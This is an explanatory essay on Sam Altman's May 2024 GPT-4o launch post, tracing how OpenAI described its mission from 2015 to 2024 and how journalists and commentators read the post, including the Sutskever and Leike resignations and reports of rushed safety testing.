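# Sam Altman's May 2024 GPT-4o post and OpenAI's account of its mission

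## What Altman wrote on the day GPT-4o was launched

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022. Sam Altman, its chief executive, founded it with several others in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to fund larger-scale research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit still controls the business, which in October 2025 became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

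On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model, and Altman published a short post about it on his personal blog. Most of the post is ordinary launch-day enthusiasm, but two sentences in the middle are about OpenAI's broader role. Altman wrote that OpenAI's founders had expected to create AI and use it to benefit the world themselves, but that it now looked as if other people would use OpenAI's AI to create the benefits. Some readers took this to be a change of mission.

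### The launch

GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") handles text, images and audio in one neural network. ChatGPT could already talk, but it used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the model writing the reply received only text, without the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-4o could answer in 320 milliseconds on average, about the pace of human conversation, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). Developers who pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software, through its API, got GPT-4o at half the price and twice the speed of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo.

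The main point of Altman's post was that people who paid nothing would get the model too. Until then they had used GPT-3.5, an older text-only model, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop*. Now they would have GPT-4o along with web search, data analysis, file uploads and the GPT Store, a catalogue of custom chatbots built by other users. OpenAI's companion announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, said that free users could send only a limited number of messages before ChatGPT switched them back to GPT-3.5, while subscribers to the Plus plan could send up to five times as many. Even so, Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that OpenAI had never before directly offered its "best" model to people who did not pay.

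### The post, claim by claim

The post runs to fewer than 300 words. Altman's blog shows no date on it, but VentureBeat reprinted the whole text on launch day.

Altman opened *GPT-4o* by writing that "a key part of our mission" was to put very capable AI tools in people's hands "for free (or at a great price)". OpenAI's formal mission doesn't mention tools or prices, so this was an interpretation, and one he had used before. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that giving people powerful technology for free was among the most important things OpenAI did, and "part of our mission" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the same point on stage at the launch, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Rolls Out Next Evolution of ChatGPT* (2024). On 10 May, Altman presumably already knew about the launch planned for that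 Monday. In an All-In podcast episode that day, *In conversation with Sam Altman*, he said he was sad that OpenAI had not worked out how to give free users GPT-4-level technology, because it was so expensive.

Next Altman wrote that he was proud to have made "the best model in the world" free in ChatGPT, "without ads or anything like that". The boast goes a little further than OpenAI's own announcement, in which the company claimed only to match GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, with real gains in other languages, vision and audio. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* that rivals including Google and Anthropic said their models equalled or beat GPT-4 on some tests. Altman's remark about ads described ChatGPT as it stood in May 2024, and he made no promise about later years. OpenAI announced its plan to test ads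 in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).

Altman then wrote the two sentences that people remember. The "initial conception", he said, was that OpenAI would "create AI and use it to create all sorts of benefits". Instead, it now looked as though OpenAI would create AI and "other people will use it to create all sorts of amazing things", from which everyone would benefit. He didn't say when or why this had changed. "It now looks like" presents the change as a forecast, as though it had happened to OpenAI, but a company that builds the app, sets the prices and decides what to release has a large say in the matter. On the All-In podcast three days earlier, he had been more open about his preference, saying that people inventing the future with cheap tools "seems like a much better path" than a "magic AGI in the sky" inventing it for them. He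 also thought things were heading that way, and the post included only this forecast, not the preference.

"We are a business and will find plenty of things to charge for," Altman went on, and the income from paying customers would help pay for free service to "(hopefully) billions of people". "A business" described OpenAI only loosely in 2024, because a nonprofit controlled the business. OpenAI (2024) explained in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that under the 2019 arrangement, investors and employees could take profits up to a cap and the rest would go to the nonprofit. Altman mentioned only the free service as a use for the income. In a Stanford talk, *The Possibilities of AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2024), he said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, so long as it could pay its bills and eventually create far more value than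 that for society.

The second half of the post is about the new voice and video mode, "the best computer interface I've ever used", which felt to Altman like AI from the movies. He looked forward to adding optional personalization, access to the user's information and the ability to act on the user's behalf. None of this was ready, though OpenAI planned to give the new voice mode to some Plus subscribers in the following weeks. One of the two things Altman highlighted was therefore free, but the public could not yet get the other even by paying. The assistant he described also fits a little awkwardly with the sentence about "other people", because it is OpenAI's own product and would do a good deal of the work itself.

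### Two ways to deliver a benefit

Under the old plan, called *direct provision* here, OpenAI itself uses its AI to produce benefits, such as a new medicine, and passes them on. Under the new plan, called *tool provision* here, OpenAI supplies the AI and other people use it to produce the benefits.

| | Direct provision | Tool provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what to make? | OpenAI picks the disease | A drug company picks the disease |
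| Who does the work? | OpenAI's staff and models find the compound, and OpenAI arranges the trials | The drug company's scientists, with OpenAI's model as one of their instruments |
| Who gets paid? | OpenAI, unless it gives the drug away | The drug company earns from the drug, and OpenAI earns a fee for the use of its model |
| Who answers for harm? | OpenAI, as the drug's maker | The drug company, as the drug's maker, and OpenAI for whatever else its model lets people do |

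The plans also differ in how the medicine reaches people who cannot afford it. Under direct provision, OpenAI is responsible for getting it to them. It has promised to benefit all of humanity, and because it owns the drug, it can give it away. Under tool provision, the drug company sets the price, and no one is obliged to work on diseases that are unprofitable to treat. But thousands of laboratories can choose their own problems, using knowledge that OpenAI lacks.

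Altman's case for the trade rests on his confidence in people. At Stanford he said that "if you give people more leverage, they do more amazing things" and that "we all get to benefit from that", and he thought all of history suggested this. He may be right that people will do more amazing things, but it is less obvious that everyone will benefit, since plenty of inventions have taken decades to reach the poor. The post simply includes the benefit to everyone in its forecast.

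Harm is the hardest of the four questions under tool provision, because the same model that helps one customer find a drug might help another make a poison. Altman also discussed this at Stanford, where he said that a person can do great things with a hammer or kill someone with it, and that a powerful tool gives power to whoever holds it unless its makers constrain what people can do. He did not think this absolved OpenAI from trying to limit the damage. OpenAI makes a firmer commitment in its Charter, to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity". So even by OpenAI's account, supplying the tool does not pass all of the responsibility to the user.

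The line between the plans is harder to draw for a tutoring service. It would be direct provision if OpenAI designed a course, ran it on its own models and offered it to schools, and tool provision if an education company built a tutor on the API and sold it. But a student can also ask ChatGPT directly for help with fractions. The student decides what to learn, as with any tool, but OpenAI's model generates the explanation, OpenAI receives any subscription money, and there is no education company to complain to if the explanation is wrong. Altman's sentence covers this case only if the student counts as the creator.

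### Who the "other people" are

That depends on whom Altman meant by "other people." He could have meant ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than a hundred million a week at the time, or the developers who pay for the API. He could also have meant a group in between, the users who build custom chatbots inside ChatGPT for others to use. Murati talked about this last group at the launch, giving the examples of professors who make content for their students and podcasters who make it for their listeners.

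The "other people" in Altman's post are more likely ChatGPT's users than developers who use the API. His two sentences on who will use AI come between one about free ChatGPT and one about free service for billions, and the API is not free. His remarks on the All-In podcast also fit this reading. He described OpenAI making tools "super widely available", free or not very expensive, so that people could use them to invent the future.

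Still, Altman may have meant developers. "Amazing things that we all benefit from" describes a new company's product better than most of what people type into a chatbot, and OpenAI had halved the API price that day. Or perhaps he meant anyone with access and didn't distinguish between developers and chatbot users.

Who the creators are affects what kind of company OpenAI would become. If they are ChatGPT's users, OpenAI has to run a consumer product for a large part of the world, and keep it attractive and paid for. If they are developers, OpenAI is closer to a supplier, running a platform that others build on, and the public may never see its name. A company can do both, as OpenAI did in 2024, but it may then compete with its own customers. For example, an OpenAI assistant that tutors well threatens a firm selling a tutor built on the API.

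### The mission and the means

In the post, Altman revised his account of how the benefits of AI would arrive, but he did not write that the mission had changed. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit everyone, and it doesn't specify who turns the AI into benefits. OpenAI could pursue it by providing tools to others or by providing the benefits directly. Altman also distinguished the mission from the means of achieving it in other talks that spring. "Our mission hasn't changed," he said at Stanford, though the company's structure had changed and would change again. On the All-In podcast, he described the mission as building towards AGI and working out how to distribute its benefits broadly, and said he expected to change strategy "many more times". OpenAI made the same distinction that December about its 2019 rewording of the mission: "The words and approach changed to serve the same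 goal".

This defence is sound within limits, but it is easy to make because a mission as broad as OpenAI's can survive almost any change of plan. Altman himself blurred the distinction between mission and strategy when he called free tools "a key part of our mission". By that standard, if OpenAI stopped offering good tools for free or at a low price, it would be giving up part of its mission rather than only changing its strategy.

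OpenAI's mission is about AGI, but in the post Altman wrote only of creating "AI". If he meant models like GPT-4o, his point was that the benefits had begun to arrive before AGI. OpenAI later described its first product similarly, as a way to start delivering benefits without waiting for AGI. If he meant AGI, he was making a much bolder prediction that a system able to outperform people at most paid work will still be a tool in other people's hands, and that they, rather than the system or its owner, will create things with it.

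Altman also doesn't mention safety in the post, but OpenAI published a scorecard that day rating GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. More than 70 outside experts had tested the model for problems. Altman doesn't mention the nonprofit either, even where he calls OpenAI a business, or open-source release, which would have let anyone download and modify the model. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI had announced no open-source release of GPT-4o, and that critics such as Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a rival, saw this as straying from the founding mission. Altman had responded to this criticism on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March, saying that the kind of "open" that mattered to the mission was free access to powerful tools, and that with hindsight he would have picked a different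 name for the company. A launch post this short can leave out a lot for innocent reasons, so these omissions don't prove much.

Altman had recently described OpenAI's beginnings differently from the "initial conception" in his post. "We were just gonna be like an AI research lab," he said in the talk that Stanford eCorner published on 1 May, adding that the founders had not expected to have a product and had wanted to push AI research forward. On the All-In podcast he recalled a first day on which the staff wondered what to do next and thought of writing some papers or standing around a whiteboard. He did not mention a plan to use AI to produce benefits for the world in either account. The accounts can be reconciled with the post, since a lab with no product in mind may still have had a hazy idea of what it would do with AGI once it had built one, but "initial conception" sounds much more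 settled than that.

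## What OpenAI had said it would do with its AI, 2015 to April 2024

Altman's account of an "initial conception" is a claim about what a handful of people had in mind in 2015, and much of what they wrote to each other at the time is now public. Some of their emails came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts them in date order. Each side chose emails that helped its case, so the record is partial, but it is still better evidence than anyone's memory nine years later.

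The emails only partly support Altman's account. The founders did expect to build AGI themselves, and for years they had no plan to sell anything. But from the start they also wanted AI in the hands of individuals, which is close to what Altman presented as the new plan in 2024.

### The founding

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit".

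A month later he sent Musk a fuller plan. He wanted the lab "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". This is the closest the emails come to the 2024 post's "create AI and use it". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. They were Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Musk replied, "Agree on all." All five names appear in the LessWrong compilation, but three are blacked out in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

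Altman put both plans into one email. Having a committee of five choose the uses of the world's first general AI is a very literal form of direct provision, while "individual empowerment" sounds like tool provision. He didn't explain how the two fitted together. Perhaps he imagined the foundation giving people access to the AI, with the committee stepping in only for hard cases. By November he was proposing bylaws that would require OpenAI's board to agree before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Such a rule makes most sense if OpenAI would normally release its technology.

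Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the launch statement's opening on 8 December, and both versions had OpenAI spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible". The final text said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" (OpenAI, 2015). People use an extension of their will, so this wording also suggests that OpenAI meant to provide AI as a tool. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both give the rest of the sentence as "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", which leaves out the safety condition the founders had attached to wide distribution.

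The launch statement is weaker evidence of a plan than it looks, because Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. In it, OpenAI made a concrete offer of research in the form of papers, code and any patents. It also expected to work with companies to "research and deploy new technologies", so even at the launch it did not expect to deploy everything alone.

Altman went much further in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quoted him as saying that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and that it would be open source and "useable by everyone". Anyone could repurpose the technology without having to share the result. If Altman meant this, OpenAI originally planned to provide tools for others to use, on more generous terms than he described in 2024.

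Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought the plan was dangerous. He argued that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, sharing it widely would stop any one company from gaining too much power. But if it went quickly from modest to superhuman ability, open release would let the most careless developer set the pace for everybody. He also complained that both sides kept asking who would "use" a superhuman AI when nobody knew whether people could control one. The same complaint applies to Altman's sentence about "other people", if the AI in that sentence is AGI.

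On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance emailed Musk a link to the essay. Musk forwarded the email to his fellow founders, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. Sutskever conceded that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange against Musk, but the quotation in the body of its post stops just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

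Sutskever didn't say what the fruits were. They could be medicines that OpenAI discovers, or access to a finished model whose workings stay secret, which is roughly what OpenAI sells today. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, was just as vague that March when he drafted answers for a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that OpenAI might one day stop giving away its research, but it would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". He was clearer about why individuals should have AI, writing that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. At that stage, OpenAI also meant to share the work of building AI. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) compared with later ones, it wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology".

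Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, suspects that OpenAI was never the altruistic venture it appeared to be, and that Musk and Altman wanted to use it for their own aims, such as slowing Google down. Altman's first email gives this view some support. But the founders wrote to each other in private about spreading the benefits in much the same terms as they used in public, which they had little reason to do if the idea was only for show.

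### Waiting for AGI

By early 2018 OpenAI badly needed money. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that a for-profit OpenAI might attract investors, but that building a product from scratch "would steal focus from AI research". He suggested that Tesla's revenue pay for the research instead. Brockman wrote to Musk the same evening that he wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit. Both men treated products only as a source of money, and neither suggested that people might benefit from AI through a product.

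The Charter followed in April and committed OpenAI to use any influence it obtained over AGI's deployment "to ensure it is used for the benefit of all". The wording doesn't specify who would use the AGI, so it fits either plan. OpenAI also counted its mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", but these "others" are people who might build beneficial AGI, not the "other people" in Altman's 2024 post, who use what OpenAI builds. The Charter does leave some room for products, since OpenAI expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI" and meant to lead in areas that suited its mission.

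In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, its for-profit arm. First-round investors could make at most 100 times their money, or $100 million on a $1 million investment. Altman told Musk that the investors understood they "should never expect a profit". OpenAI (2019) nonetheless expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. It described its method as "attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". Some of those benefits would be the profits above the cap, which the nonprofit could pass on, and this is the clearest case for direct provision in OpenAI's public documents.

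OpenAI said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. In the draft that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, OpenAI also described itself as "open to non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing". It had therefore at least thought about selling access to its technology, but it cut that clause before publication.

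Altman described the plan most bluntly that May, when Connie Loizos interviewed him at an event held by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. As Merchant recounts, he said that OpenAI had no idea how it might one day generate revenue, but had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way" to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman told them they could laugh, but he actually believed this would happen. Levine (2025) still called the interview famous six years later in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*.

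In this plan OpenAI both creates the AI and uses it, as in the first half of Altman's 2024 contrast. But he was talking about paying investors, and it doesn't follow that he expected OpenAI to cure diseases or run schools the same way. Two months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, and Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, was already describing "a very different OpenAI" from the one its founders had announced.

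### Selling the tools

In June 2020, fifteen months after it had ruled out commercial products for the time being, OpenAI began selling access to its language models, including GPT-3, through an API. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalled that the staff thought GPT-3 was cool but "couldn't figure out what to do with it", and that the company needed far more money to build GPT-4. An API helped with both problems, since developers would pay for the model and look for uses for it. If he remembered correctly, OpenAI began providing tools to others partly because it had a model and no good use for it. That makes the phrase "it now looks like" in his May 2024 post a bit more believable, because OpenAI may not have planned the change.

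The API also fitted Sutskever's old distinction, because customers could use the model without getting the science behind it. But it was very different from what Altman had told Levy. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, charged for each use and could cut a customer off, none of which it could have done with open-source software.

Altman still saw a use for giving models away. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quoted after the court case made it public, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability, a competitor, did. He wrote that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A free tool can both benefit the public and hurt competitors, but Altman did not mention the second motive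 in his 2024 post. Also in October 2022, he defended the capped-profit structure to Musk as a way to raise capital and still "give the AGI to humanity".

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, free to use, and gained a million users within days. The public could now use OpenAI's models without waiting for a developer to build something with them. By January investors had reportedly valued the company at just under $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023), less than four years after Altman had said he had no idea how it would make money. He had already written on Twitter that OpenAI would "have to monetize it somehow at some point", and a subscription trial soon followed. A second Fortune (2023) article cited former employees who had left over "cultural and strategic shifts", including less emphasis on democratizing AI. Millions of people were getting access for the first time, so the former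 employees presumably had in mind something closer to the openness of 2015.

OpenAI also had a safety argument for releasing products early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that it wanted to deploy increasingly powerful systems so that people and institutions could adapt gradually and put regulation in place. By this reasoning, releasing tools before AGI would be worthwhile even if they did only modest good.

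### The same argument, ten weeks early

Altman and four other founders had already made most of the GPT-4o post's argument on 5 March 2024, in OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawsuit. One heading reads, "We advance our mission by building widely-available beneficial tools." Their examples were Albania speeding up its European Union accession, Iceland preserving its language, a Rhode Island healthcare provider simplifying its surgical consent forms, and Digital Green reducing the cost of advising farmers in Kenya and India. In each example, somebody outside OpenAI does the work with its models, but none of them is an ordinary person chatting with ChatGPT. This is weak evidence against reading Altman's "other people" as mainly ChatGPT users. Later that month, Altman told Lex Fridman that free access to powerful tools was part of the mission, and pointed out that the free version of ChatGPT carried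 no ads.

Only the contrast with an earlier plan was new in May. In March, facing a lawsuit, the founders wrote that they had pursued the mission "every step of the way", and they presented tools as a natural part of it. In May, Altman presented the same tools as a departure from what the founders had first imagined. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI had good legal reasons in March not to dwell on the change.

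### How far Altman's account holds

| When | Statement or action | Which plan it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2015 | Altman's plan for individual empowerment, with a committee of five | Elements of both |
| December 2015 | Launch statement and Levy interview | Tool provision |
| January and March 2016 | Sutskever on "fruits", Brockman on "benefits" | Fits either |
| April 2018 | Charter | Fits either |
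| March 2019 | For-profit arm, with no commercial products | Direct provision |
| May 2019 | Altman's remark on returns | Direct provision |
| June 2020 | API | Tool provision |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Tool provision, through OpenAI's own product |
| March 2024 | Reply to Musk and Fridman interview | Tool provision |

The best evidence for direct provision comes from 2019, more than three years after the founding. Altman's account is therefore a poor description of how OpenAI talked at its launch, though a fair one of how it talked just before it had anything to sell. He might answer that in 2015 the founders still expected to create the AI and decide what to do with it, and that they had decided to give it to everyone. The June 2015 email supports that answer. But in that case the initial conception already included "other people" using the AI, which removes most of the contrast in his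 post.

OpenAI changed the terms of access more than it changed who had access. In 2015 Altman promised technology that anyone could take and modify. By 2024 OpenAI was offering a service it controlled, which some people used for free and others paid for.

Altman's "now" also dates the change too late, because OpenAI had been supplying tools for other people to build with since June 2020, nearly four years before the post. In 2020 he could still have regarded the API as a way to fund OpenAI until it had AGI and could use it itself. That view became harder to hold after ChatGPT, and by March 2024 he had signed a statement that OpenAI advanced its mission by building tools.

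## How observers read the post in 2024

Few writers discussed Altman's two sentences about who would use the AI. Most coverage of the launch was about the voice demonstration, which reminded people of Samantha, the AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on X. Two writers who did comment on the passage were Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge, and M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass.

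### What the two writers made of it

Kylie Robison wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-4o, a faster model that’s free for all ChatGPT users* that Altman had "acknowledged that the vision had shifted". That is fair, since Altman described an "initial conception" and followed it with "instead", and Robison wrote "vision", not "mission". But she summarised the old vision as a wish to "create all sorts of benefits for the world", leaving out that OpenAI was going to use the AI itself. The contrast in the post is about who uses the AI, so without that detail a reader could think OpenAI had once wanted to benefit the world and now wanted something else.

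She then reminded readers that critics had attacked OpenAI for not open-sourcing its advanced models. She wrote that Altman "seems to be saying" that the company now meant to offer them to developers through paid APIs and let those developers do the creating. OpenAI had in fact mostly moved away from open source after GPT-3, and even more so after GPT-4, according to a later article in The Decoder, with Altman giving safety as the main reason. But he doesn't mention open source in the post, and it doesn't fit his contrast, because an open-source model is also a tool for other people and the move to paid access didn't change who does the creating.

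Robison's version is arguably better history than Altman's, given what he had promised in 2015. It has less support as a reading of the post, which mentions neither APIs nor developers. She may have been thinking of his thread on X that day, where he told developers about the lower API price. But OpenAI introduced the free version of ChatGPT as "in line with our mission", so the company was not presenting the API as the only way for people to benefit, and Robison was right to qualify her claim with "seems".

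In *The GPT-4o Asteroid*, Siegler was more enthusiastic about the passage. He thought it framed both the new product and, "it seems, the company as a whole going forward". He wrote that it sounded "a bit flippant, and perhaps it is", but that it was a great way to put a mission in plain English. He didn't say which part was flippant, but he may well have meant "will find plenty of things to charge for", a casual way for the head of a company controlled by a nonprofit to talk about revenue.

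Siegler's reading depends on Altman's loose use of the word "mission". Altman called cheap or free tools "a key part" of OpenAI's mission, and Siegler treated the passage as a statement of the whole mission. If he was right, OpenAI's chief executive was restating the company's purpose around tools, which would make the post more important than its length suggests. But Siegler spent most of his piece on voice, comparing Alexa and Siri to dinosaurs looking up at an asteroid, and he saw no break with the past in Altman's post.

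His copy also preserves an earlier wording. It has "we've the best model" where the post now reads "we've made the best model", and "compute interface" instead of "computer interface". So Altman edited the text after publishing it, but the two sentences about who will use the AI are the same in both versions.

### How the post changed in retelling

ChannelNews' *GPT-4 Gets New Free Iteration, Available For Everyone* soon repeated Robison's account without her hedge. It follows her article almost paragraph by paragraph but doesn't name The Verge. It changed her statement that Altman "acknowledged" a shift to say he admitted to one, and replaced "seems to be saying" with "Altman revealed" in the passage about paid APIs. A reader of the ChannelNews article would believe that Altman had announced a move to selling models to developers, but he had made no such announcement, and the API already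 existed.

In *Sam Altman talks P-Doom, AI Girlfriends and the Future Vision*, Miguel Cordeiro quoted Altman's sentence about being a business to show how OpenAI's initial vision had evolved. He printed the sentence twice, once accurately and once reworded but still in quotation marks, with OpenAI finding "numerous opportunities to monetize our services". He left out both sentences about who would use the AI, so his account presented the change of vision as simply a decision to make money.

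Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, described the post as being about GPT-4o's value as an interface and quoted only from the half about voice. He also wrote that "Altman said there won't be ads on ChatGPT", though Altman had said only that there were none at the time.

Elsewhere the passage drew little notice. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GPT-4o* put Altman's line about "AI from the movies" under its headline. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI news, introduced Altman's message and went straight on to the voice demos. This was reasonable, since people could see the demos and the passage was two sentences of reflection that announced no decision. Anyone who says the post was widely received as a change of mission is therefore mostly relying on one paragraph in The Verge and the articles that copied it.

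### The launch as a commercial strategy

Many more writers discussed why OpenAI was giving its best model away, and most thought the aim was to beat competitors. Metz and Ghaffary described OpenAI as a start-up trying to keep its lead in an "increasingly crowded market". Robison was sure that OpenAI had timed the launch for the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. GZERO Media's *Google and OpenAI’s competition heats up* suggested that OpenAI might need to "hook users" before the excitement about AI faded or Google overtook it.

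The journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2024) made the fullest argument in *OpenAI Wants to Get Big Fast, and 4 More Takeaways*, writing that OpenAI was "practically daring" companies to build with its newest model by making it cheaper and faster. Projects that had looked too expensive would now be worth reconsidering. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told him that lower costs still had a disproportionate effect on what people could build. Kantrowitz thought that getting the technology to as many developers as possible mattered more than the model's flirtatious voice, and that it could keep OpenAI ahead for some time unless the price of AI fell close to zero.

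He considered the free version of ChatGPT a riskier bet because some subscribers might stop paying $20 a month. But he thought boosting ChatGPT mattered more than that revenue. Its growth had "flatlined", and the launch had revived interest that OpenAI would waste if new visitors got an inferior model.

Every (2024), a business newsletter, focused on consumers and described a familiar Silicon Valley plan: release great technology, raise a lot of money to make it cheap, and get it to as many people as possible. The aim was to keep ChatGPT synonymous with this generation of AI products. On this view, OpenAI didn't need a smarter model every time, because GPT-4 was already good enough for most everyday uses and its price had been the obstacle. Every put ChatGPT's users at more than 100 million a month and calculated that, assuming 5 percent of them paid, more than 95 million people had just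 received a better model. Free access had limits, but the upgrade was clearly very large.

Romero agreed that a free GPT-4o was "devastating" for rivals who were charging $20 a month for worse models. He also thought OpenAI had learned from its mistake of not letting free users try GPT-4, which left them with no idea what they would be paying for. But he couldn't see why people like him would keep subscribing, and guessed that OpenAI now wanted to make its money from businesses and API customers. Mowshowitz added that free users supply data, which could justify running the service at a loss if the loss was small enough to survive. He suspected that OpenAI's own costs had fallen by much more than half.

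Later evidence on who was paying OpenAI is mixed. Merchant reported in December 2024 that OpenAI estimated business customers were its most valuable line by a considerable margin. The largest was the consulting firm PwC, with 101,000 seats. But Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI is an App Company Now*, cited leaked projections in which OpenAI put ChatGPT ahead of the underlying technology in every year to at least 2029. Both accounts can be right, because a firm that buys ChatGPT for its staff is a business customer of OpenAI's own app. Neither offers much support for ChannelNews's claim that Altman had revealed OpenAI was becoming mainly a supplier of paid APIs.

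These commercial readings can be reconciled with the post. Kantrowitz, a business journalist, describes a strategy of having as many developers as possible build as many uses as possible, which is a form of tool provision. He and the others add a motive. In their accounts, OpenAI serves people for free so that it can dominate the market and charge for things later, whereas Altman's post presents charging some people as a way to serve others for free. The launch can't show which purpose came first, because free access served both in May 2024. A free service that cost OpenAI a lot and gained it nothing would be a better test, but none of these writers had an example of one.

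### The resignations and the safety tests

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, was more worried about what the launch showed about OpenAI's character. *OpenAI chases Her*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, presents the launch as the end of a move from deliberation about existential risk to "a new era of product-first competition". He granted that free assistants for everyone fulfilled OpenAI's mission "from one angle". But OpenAI had just said that it was exploring whether to let its models produce sexual content for adults, and Lambert thought that if the assistants became AI girlfriends, the company would violate the most important part of its mission.

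He also noticed that Google had presented its new AI that week as a set of tools, while OpenAI had presented a single product with a personality. OpenAI's presentation seems at odds with a post about other people creating things.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced on 14 May that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned soon after. The team worked on how to control AI much more capable than people. Lambert wrote that one way to read the departures was that OpenAI was "no longer a company defined by their models, but by their products". He added that this was okay as long as OpenAI was honest about it when it tried to influence policy.

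Sutskever's departure is weak evidence for that reading. He had played little active part in the company since November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman, a move he at first supported. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Leike was much more direct, writing on X on 17 May that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Leike's team competed with products for resources, so he was not a neutral witness, but he was well placed to see which side was getting them. Altman conceded a good part of the complaint, replying that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it.

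On 28 May OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee and, in the same announcement, said it had begun training its next frontier model. Merchant saw this as a way to limit the damage from a run of scandals, above all the actress Scarlett Johansson's accusation that OpenAI had imitated her voice. The committee was at least a relevant response to the resignations, but announcing it alongside a more powerful model was odd.

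Later in the year, two newspapers reported on the safety testing of GPT-4o itself. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the testing into about a week to meet the model's launch date, and that some employees were unhappy about it. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked very long days before the launch without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI stood by its assessment that the model was a medium risk and could be released under its rules.

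If the Journal was right, the rush mattered, because more time might have changed the decision. That doesn't mean GPT-4o was very dangerous. Mowshowitz, who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, wrote in launch week that he was "mostly not worried" about it, since it was easier to use than earlier models but not much smarter. But he wanted more transparency about the testing, and the later reports gave good reason to want it. They are troubling mainly because OpenAI might do the same with a more capable model under a similar deadline.

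### Whether the post was a sign of productization

Leike's complaint and the two reports are good evidence of productization, in which a research organisation turns its work into products and takes on the deadlines and priorities that go with them. They provide very little evidence of what Altman meant. His two sentences are about who will create things with AI, while Leike and the newspapers wrote about how carefully OpenAI checks its AI before releasing it. These issues are separate, because a company could test its tools for a year before supplying them to other people, or it could keep its AI to itself, use it to design a medicine and rush the trials.

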